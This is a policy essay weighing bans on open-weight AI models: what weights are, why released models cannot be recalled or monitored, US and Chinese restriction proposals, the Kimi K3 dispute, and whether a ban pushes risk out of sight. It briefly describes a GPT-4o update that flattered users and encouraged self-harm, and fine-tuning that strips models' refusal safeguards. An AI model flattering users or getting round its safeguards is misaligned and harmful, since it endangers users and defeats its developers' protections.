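# Whether banning open-weight AI models reduces risk or hides it

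## What open-weight models are and why they are hard to govern

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Most well-known AI systems are closed. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, for example, run on computers that their developers or partners control, and customers send in questions and receive answers. Open-weight models appeal to researchers, small companies and governments that would rather not depend on a foreign supplier. They are also useful to criminals, and nobody can recall them after release. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban in 2026. Critics argue that a ban would push the same activity to places where nobody can monitor it, while supporters of restriction reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish at all. Both sides accept the same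 basic technical facts about what a person with a copy can do.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large calculation that converts text into numbers and combines them with billions or trillions of stored values, called weights, to predict what text should follow. The developer starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, by computer rather than by hand, until the predictions are good. This process is called training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly defines weights as the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that map inputs to outputs.

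Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts. But a trained model is a set of files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, that is three terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive but not in the memory of any ordinary computer. Running the model takes a bank of specialised chips. Many open-weight models are far smaller, and the small ones improve quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). So "anyone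 can run it" is true of small models, but only people who can afford to buy or rent the hardware can run the largest ones.

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's or its partners' machines. Users send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and whoever runs the service can read, filter, and log each request, or close the user's account. Downloaded weights run on whatever machine the user picks, and the developer receives none of the requests.

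Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through cloud companies that run the models for paying customers. The cloud company can monitor the traffic much as a closed developer would, but a customer who dislikes the terms can use the same model elsewhere.

### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open source", mostly wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the weights plus the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of the data. Bengio and colleagues set out the options as a scale, which runs roughly like this:

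| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app | Use the model inside that app | Midjourney v7 |
| An API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
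| Weights, data and training code | Retrace how the developer made the model | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Very few developers release as much as the bottom row describes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. The licence for Meta's Llama models also fails to meet the definition. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

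The missing data matters to a scientist studying why a model behaves as it does, but hardly at all to someone who wants to misuse the model, since the weights are enough for that. The important distinction for governance is therefore between models offered through an API and models that can be downloaded. Zhang (2026) makes the same distinction in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down while it is available only through an API, but can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights.

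### What a holder of the weights can do

A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is a legal promise with no technical means of enforcing it. In practice, anyone who has the files can do the following without asking permission.

People who download an open-weight model can run it offline, with no account and no outside log of what they type. Mozilla gives the benign example of an app that lets East African farmers photograph a sick cassava plant and learn what is wrong with it, even where there is no signal, because the model runs on the phone.

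Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model already has its language ability and most of its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compress it, usually by rounding the weights. Rounding them from sixteen bits each to four, for example, cuts the model to a quarter of its size but reduces its quality somewhat. A model that needed a data centre may then fit on a much smaller machine.

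People who modify an open-weight model can republish the result, called a derivative model, and others can modify that in turn. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these chains often involve several developers in several countries. Any of them can insert a hidden flaw, and if the model causes harm, it is difficult to say who should be held responsible.

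### Why this is hard to govern

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights that August, and people now download the model more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face alone. A platform can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. The developer can also offer a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it.

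Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so whoever runs the model can leave them off. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights themselves, but researchers have shown in repeated experiments that fine-tuning can remove it. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of the open-weight text models in circulation have been fine-tuned for this purpose. They conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and that developers can at best make removal burdensome.

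Finally, the developer of an open-weight model does not see how people use it. A closed developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and ban people, but the publisher of an open-weight model gets a download count, from which it can learn very little about what people did with the model. Regulators therefore lack good evidence on how much harm open-weight models do and how much good.

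Zhang, drawing on work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Two are the inability to withdraw the model and the inability to monitor it. The other three, which most users would consider advantages, are wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. All five follow from the user having the files, so it is hard to see how a law could remove the first two and keep the rest.

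### What openness is good for

Lower price is the best-measured benefit of open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models the same hacking exercises and recorded the cost at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

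The discount is smaller for the most capable models. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million of output. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), but the same price as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. Unlike OpenAI, though, Moonshot can be undercut on its own model, because any cloud company with enough chips can host Kimi.

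Open weights can help protect privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own servers sends no patient records to an AI company. Under some data laws, this may be the only way for some users to use a capable model.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the supplier. AISI notes that once an open-weight model is in use, its provider can neither alter nor retire it, which matters a lot to a business that has built a product around the model's behaviour. Suppliers can also run out of capacity. Moonshot unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because its computers could not meet demand. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model, as Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This is partly why a company would give away something so expensive, since outside hosting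 spreads the model much further than the company's own hardware could. Other users have no supplier to rely on. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

Of the benefits of open weights, outside research bears most directly on safety. Some research requires the weights themselves, especially the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. AISI counts some of its Model Transparency team's work in this category. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best available at the time. When more people can examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. CSET adds that many would-be researchers lack the computing power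 to do much with the access they have.

Some of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most powerful models. The cassava app runs on a phone and isn't a plausible tool for building a weapon. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The difficult cases are the strongest open-weight models, so it matters how strong they are.

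### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Moonshot leads on general ability, and Z.ai led on cybersecurity in October 2026. The other major Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo. Meta published the Llama series, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

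The most recent general measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts older and newer models on a common scale, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

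This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the extra 29 days accumulated after that. Lags on the day of release are steadier to compare: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. They show no obvious trend. Raschka also warns that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag larger.

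The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where much of the worry about misuse lies. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), used Epoch AI's index of hacking-related tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models with 160 points, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

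The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI has since tested that model on three simulated computer networks and found that it performed comparably to a closed Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, AISI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has broadly held.

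The usual tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months when the test questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are secret. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests or because the questions leak into the training data. Mantell and Stewart report a similar pattern at Epoch AI, where staff tried six models on eleven tasks from their own jobs. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight ones struggled even there. Raschka's three-month estimate of the gap is probably at the low end.

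Older estimates of the gap between open and closed models still circulate. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that closed models were "less than one year ahead", and Epoch AI's general estimates were three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap was much larger in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four tests into one score and got 39.9 for Meta's open-weight Llama 2, released that year, and 75.7 for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and the closed GPT-4o scored 95.5.

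AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without the safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5, going by AISI's three networks, defenders had from June until 4 November.

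## What a ban on open-weight models could forbid

A government could forbid several different acts to keep dangerous models away from attackers, and people tend to call any such law a ban. One law might stop American companies from publishing weights but leave Chinese models on the internet. Another might stop federal agencies from buying products built on Chinese models but still let private citizens download any model. We need to know who would have to obey a ban and what it would forbid before we can judge whether it would work.

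Proposals also differ in which models they cover. A blanket ban covers all open-weight models, or all those from one country, whatever they can do. A capability-based restriction covers only models that show specified dangerous abilities in testing, such as breaking into computer networks unaided.

| Target of the law | Who must obey | What they may not do | What stays legal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
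| Publication | Developers in the country | Post weights for download | Selling access through an app or API | A Chinese scholar's "negative list" (proposal) |
| Export | Anyone in the country who holds the weights | Send them abroad without a licence | Use at home and, in the US version, publication | US rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) |
| Release after a failed safety test | Developers of the largest models | Release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Releasing everything else | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) |
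| Hosting | Platforms and cloud companies | Offer certain models without accepting liability | Running one's own copy | Draft US executive order (shelved) |
| Import | Everyone in the country | Bring in models from a named country | Using domestic models | Senator Hawley's 2025 bill (not passed) |
| Business use | Companies in sensitive sectors | Build certain models into their systems | Private use and research | Recommendation in Congress on critical infrastructure |
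| Government purchase | Agencies and contractors | Buy or use certain models | All private use | Bans on DeepSeek on government devices (in force in several places) |
| None (official warning) | Nobody | Nothing | Everything | Security advisories about Chinese developers |

### Rules for developers

The simplest law would forbid developers to publish weights. They could still train a model, use it themselves and sell access to it. But a country can enforce such a law only against developers within its jurisdiction. A US law would stop Amazon from publishing the next Ergo, but it would not stop Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models are better.

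China is in a stronger position to restrict publication, and at least one scholar there, Huang Li, wants it to. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Huang has proposed a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. The list would cover models that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, and models that could help find security flaws in computer systems. Any model that programs well can find some flaws, so without a threshold the second criterion would cover nearly every leading model.

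An export control forbids people to send something abroad without a licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued one for model weights as part of a larger rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It imposed a worldwide licensing requirement on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public, because American export law generally does not cover published information. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same files online, where every foreign government could download them. In effect, the rule protected the secrets of closed developers and would not have stopped any open release.

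The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect. Cheung and Wang write that nothing has replaced it and that the US government now has no legal tool for controlling weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Other rules would let developers publish most models but not those that fail a safety assessment. California's SB 1047 came closest to becoming law, passing the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024. It would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, whose models cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, assess the risks before release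 and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. These included attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

SB 1047 did not forbid open weights, but two of its requirements would have caused problems for developers who published them. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once other people have copies. Legislators narrowed this requirement after open-source developers objected. The duty of care also extended to derivative models, unless someone spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Since removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, a cautious developer might have concluded that it could never safely publish a model covered by the bill. Supporters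 replied that the standard did not demand certainty and that existing law already held developers to it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings, so it could create a false sense of security about smaller models. His objection is still fairly persuasive. If small models catch up with the best systems as fast as Epoch AI estimated, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. But regulators can check a training budget much more easily than whether a model is dangerous.

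More recent proposals rely on testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which developers share more capable models after demonstrating safety, and withhold or restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. DeepSeek adopted something similar as company policy on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that passes review for DeepSeek's online service will need a separate approval before the company publishes its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed models. This looks like a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. One weakness of such a test is that each release by a competitor makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek can also change the policy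 at any time.

### Rules for hosts and users

A country that cannot stop foreign developers from publishing can still regulate the companies that pass their models on. In the United States these include Hugging Face and cloud companies. The Trump administration considered an executive order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if somebody later compromised them. On paper this permits hosting. But a cloud company has not seen the training data and cannot rule out a hidden flaw, so its lawyers might well tell it to drop the models. Customers could then still download the weights and run them on their own machines. A CNAS (2026) report from June has a milder version, in which the Commerce Department would set out best practices for cloud companies to test models from untrusted developers. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security,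 is a think tank in Washington.)

An import ban reaches further because it applies to the person who downloads the model. Senator Josh Hawley introduced one in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. His bill, which Congress has not passed, would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. Read literally, it would have made it a crime for any American student to knowingly download DeepSeek's weights.

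A ban based on nationality also needs to define what counts as a Chinese model. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model inside its programming tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained", according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Cheung and Wang report more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Banning all of these would affect a lot of American and European work, but exempting them would let a company avoid the ban by slightly fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

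Rules on business use and government purchase are narrower. In November 2026, the House of Representatives' homeland security committee and its select committee on China published a joint report with twelve recommendations. One, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, is to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Under that rule, an electricity company could not use the Chinese model Kimi to help run its grid, but a games company could still use it to write dialogue.

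Proposals to limit the government's own use go back further. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* covers a report in which the China committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes a bill that would have kept Chinese AI out of federal agencies, except for research and counterterrorism. Australia, Taiwan and Texas acted sooner, barring DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

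These DeepSeek bans respond largely to the complaint that DeepSeek's app collects users' data and sends it to China, though people sometimes cite them as precedents for banning open weights. An agency that runs the published weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek no data. It might still worry about hidden flaws or political slant, but those are reasons to test the model before using it. The US government has also been inconsistent about using Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that one federal website used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

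Officials can also discourage companies from using a model without banning it. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The advisory recommends defences to the American developers and places no obligation on people who use the Chinese models. But a bank may switch suppliers if the FBI accuses its current one of theft. The June CNAS report proposes making such warnings routine, with a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Warnings are quick and need no new law, but they work best on large, cautious companies, which are probably not the most worrying users.

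### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights before the end of the month. The model beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. It also came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

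Within days, journalists reported that the Trump administration was again considering action against Chinese models. Most of the options were old, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site Axios. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered placing several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List and had circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had considered public warnings. The order on liability for hosts was another option. These plans had stalled because some officials feared they would harm innovation, but several of those officials had since left. The officials who remained reportedly preferred purchasing rules, threats of Entity List placement and publicity about security flaws, which one source called "slower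 and more durable" than a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

It isn't clear that the Entity List would achieve much here. The list names foreign organisations to which nobody may export American goods or technology without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology, but anyone in America can still download models from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which is already on the list (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committee's joint report also cites a finding by the US standards agency NIST that Z.ai's latest model is the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips and may deter some customers,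 but it does not remove the company's weights from the internet.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, thought the real motive for a crackdown was commercial, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources partly supported him, saying that major AI companies or their allies brought the administration proposals to restrict open models every few months. None of these proposals had led to a formal change in policy.

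The industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft organised. It had 235 signatory companies as of 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google initially stayed out and then signed. The letter mainly argues that outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures, that dependence on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people look for flaws and build defences. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, a position that suited Moonshot, though the letter does not mention China. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to people who run them.

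Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban justified on safety grounds, and thinks the worry was reasonable given the government's action against Anthropic's closed models that June. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" a ban and wanted narrower measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

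Moonshot published the weights the same day, one day ahead of schedule. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model up to then. Once the weights were public, the US government could regulate what Americans did with Kimi K3 but could no longer prevent its release.

The administration next favoured American open-weight models by leaving them out of its plan for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on American media, describes the plan, which the White House showed to leading AI companies on 4 August. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers are to submit voluntarily. The plan therefore exempts models that nobody can recall once they are released, even though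 it covers closed models that their developers can still withdraw. One defence is that American open models were weaker, and Xinhua reports that they might face review later if their abilities jump.

Congress also preferred competing with Chinese models to banning them. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

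The foreword to the House committees' joint report, published on 20 November, compares Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen argue that models would be even harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products. This is a decent argument for acting early and for keeping track of which models companies use. The report's first group of recommendations covers building an American alternative. The second covers knowing which models are in use, and the report proposes an "AI bill of materials", similar to a list of ingredients.

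### American policy in December 2026

No federal law stops an ordinary American company from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and building a product on it. The government has limited some official use, issued warnings and, in November, written a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced computing. AsiaOne said officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

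The newest idea, discussed by the Treasury and the White House science office, is to make American companies state publicly that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that Qwen powers its customer service agent. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models, all run through American providers that keep its data separate. Officials hope the publicity will discourage companies from using Chinese models and avoid the need for a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing. In late November it was unclear whether the plan was progressing.

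Very few people have publicly asked for a blanket ban, and no prominent participant in the dispute has publicly called for one on all open-weight models, whatever their origin or ability. Hawley's bill is the clearest example of a blanket ban, but it covers only Chinese technology. Cheung and Wang write that by July the discussion in Washington had moved towards bans by country of origin and labels showing where a model comes from. Even people who take a hard line on China often don't call for a ban. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), for instance, recommends that the United States "go on offense" against Chinese developers but rejects a ban on their models. The industry letter therefore opposed a policy that hardly anyone would defend in public, although people may have been more willing to do so in private meetings.

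No country appears to have enacted a blanket ban on open-weight models, so it is hard to say what effects one would have. Most of the evidence has to come from narrower restrictions and from attempts to ban other things that are easy to copy.

### Whether Beijing may limit releases

The restriction with the largest effect could come from China, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026, Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that any limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force.

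About ten days later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi's next point in the same speech was the need for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but hasn't decided where to draw the line. He doubts that fear of dissidents would trigger a crackdown, since the state already watches its domestic internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He finds a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

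Beijing has good reasons to keep open-weight releases going. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Outside developers and cloud companies make up for some of that shortage. Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to the models directly.

If limits come, they will probably depend on capability. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers of ordinary open models should only have to register them. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish any technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang think this tiered approach is gaining support, and by late July state television was explaining the idea to the public through a commentary account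 it runs.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, but not to foreigners using a Chinese model through an app or API. This is roughly the reverse of the American rule of January 2025, which required licences to export closed weights but exempted published ones. On 22 October a state television account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, which suggests that Beijing wants to approve releases more than it wants to end them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later.

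If Beijing started refusing approval, it would affect new open-weight models more than any American measure considered so far. The best American alternative, Ergo, trails the closed models by about twice as long as Kimi does.

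## The argument that a ban moves risk out of sight

Opponents of a ban often warn that it would drive the risky uses of AI underground. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Published weights cannot be contained. Once people have copies, no law will get them all back.
2. Many of the people a ban blocks will move to another channel, such as a foreign host or a private file exchange, and carry on.
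3. Regulators, researchers and defenders can see less of what happens in those channels.
4. Seeing less means preventing less harm.
5. So a ban can leave the risk the same or raise it.

The conclusion is only that a ban *can* backfire. Premise 2 doesn't specify how many people move, and premises 3 and 4 don't establish how much prevention is lost. Someone could accept all four premises and still support a ban if they thought enough people would give up instead of moving.

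The first premise is the least controversial, and even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against a ban, concedes it. But the premise applies only to models already published. A law against publishing the next model acts before there is anything to contain, so the argument then needs a substitute for people to move to. If the United States stopped Amazon from publishing, people could move to Moonshot's Kimi. If Beijing stopped Moonshot, users would have to make do with older or weaker models.

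### What a ban would hide

People who make this argument worry about different losses. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, written during the Kimi K3 dispute, argues that restrictions would make the models themselves "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". Anyone can now test published weights, including American security researchers and government evaluators. This is a good objection to a careless ban, but a research exemption would address most of it.

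Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that broader controls may push activity into other jurisdictions and "reduce visibility into where models are actually going".

What people do with a model is the most useful thing to observe for preventing harm. Stout points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that the owner of a hosted service is often best placed to observe this. When a model runs on the user's own machine, only the user can see how it is used. A ban can therefore hide harmful use only if the people responsible were using a monitored service before it.

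### Gomes's version

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the argument most fully. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and much of the paper is about countries that cannot train leading models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For the rest of the world, downloading and adapting a small model is often the only way to have AI that no foreign supplier controls.

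Gomes predicts that if governments severely restricted access, people would turn to "shadow AI", meaning tools they use without their employer or regulator knowing. Countries would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and demand would move to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would thus move from places that somebody can partly audit to places with hardly any oversight.

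The prediction that countries would rent AI from foreign cloud companies does not fit well with the argument that a ban hides risk. A country that rents its AI from abroad loses independence, but the cloud company can log every request, which makes the country's AI use easier to monitor. A move to Chinese providers would hide that use from Western regulators, but not from the providers or the Chinese government.

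All three predictions depend on governments restricting access "without governed alternatives". A governed alternative is a lawful channel that people are willing to use and that somebody can audit. Gomes cites monitored cloud services with subsidised access, which would keep more activity in view, although people determined to evade oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers letting weights circulate and building verification into the chips that run them.

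How far this condition holds depends on the country. An American company that lost access to Kimi could buy access to a closed model the same day, and the seller would monitor its use. Foreign customers have less reason to rely on access to closed American models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

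Gomes also concedes that access limits, licences and export controls can reduce real risks, "especially when associated with extreme capabilities or specific threats". A capability-based restriction on a handful of dangerous models would leave every other model available, so most users would have a lawful alternative from the first day. In effect, the paper argues against broad restrictions in places where users have no alternative to the restricted models.

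The evidence is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. It is mostly chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot has little in common with someone planning an attack, and the survey doesn't measure how many employees obeyed the rule. Both findings make some evasion of a ban very likely, but they are little help in estimating how much there would be.

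Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes infers that restricting open weights leaves the basic weakness in place. That is true, but OpenAI can screen what customers submit for fine-tuning or close the service, and nobody can do either for a model on someone else's computer. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to watch closed services more carefully than to leave open models alone.

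### How many harmful users a ban must stop

Some simple arithmetic helps here. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose 100 people each plan a harmful project with an open-weight model, and every project does the same damage unless somebody catches it in time. Let b be the chance of catching a project before the ban, and let a be the chance after it. Let q be the share of these people who give up because of the ban.

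Without a ban, a share 1 − b of the projects succeed. With a ban, only 1 − q of them go ahead, and 1 − a of those succeed. The ban therefore lowers total harm only if

(1 − q)(1 − a) < 1 − b, which is the same as q > (b − a)/(1 − a).

In this example, 100 people each attempt a project, defenders catch 30% of projects without a ban (b = 0.30), and a ban cuts that to 10% (a = 0.10). Without the ban, 70 projects succeed. If the ban stops ten people, the other 90 carry on and 81 succeed, so the ban makes things worse. It reduces the number of successful projects only if it stops more than 22 people. If it stops 40, 54 projects succeed.

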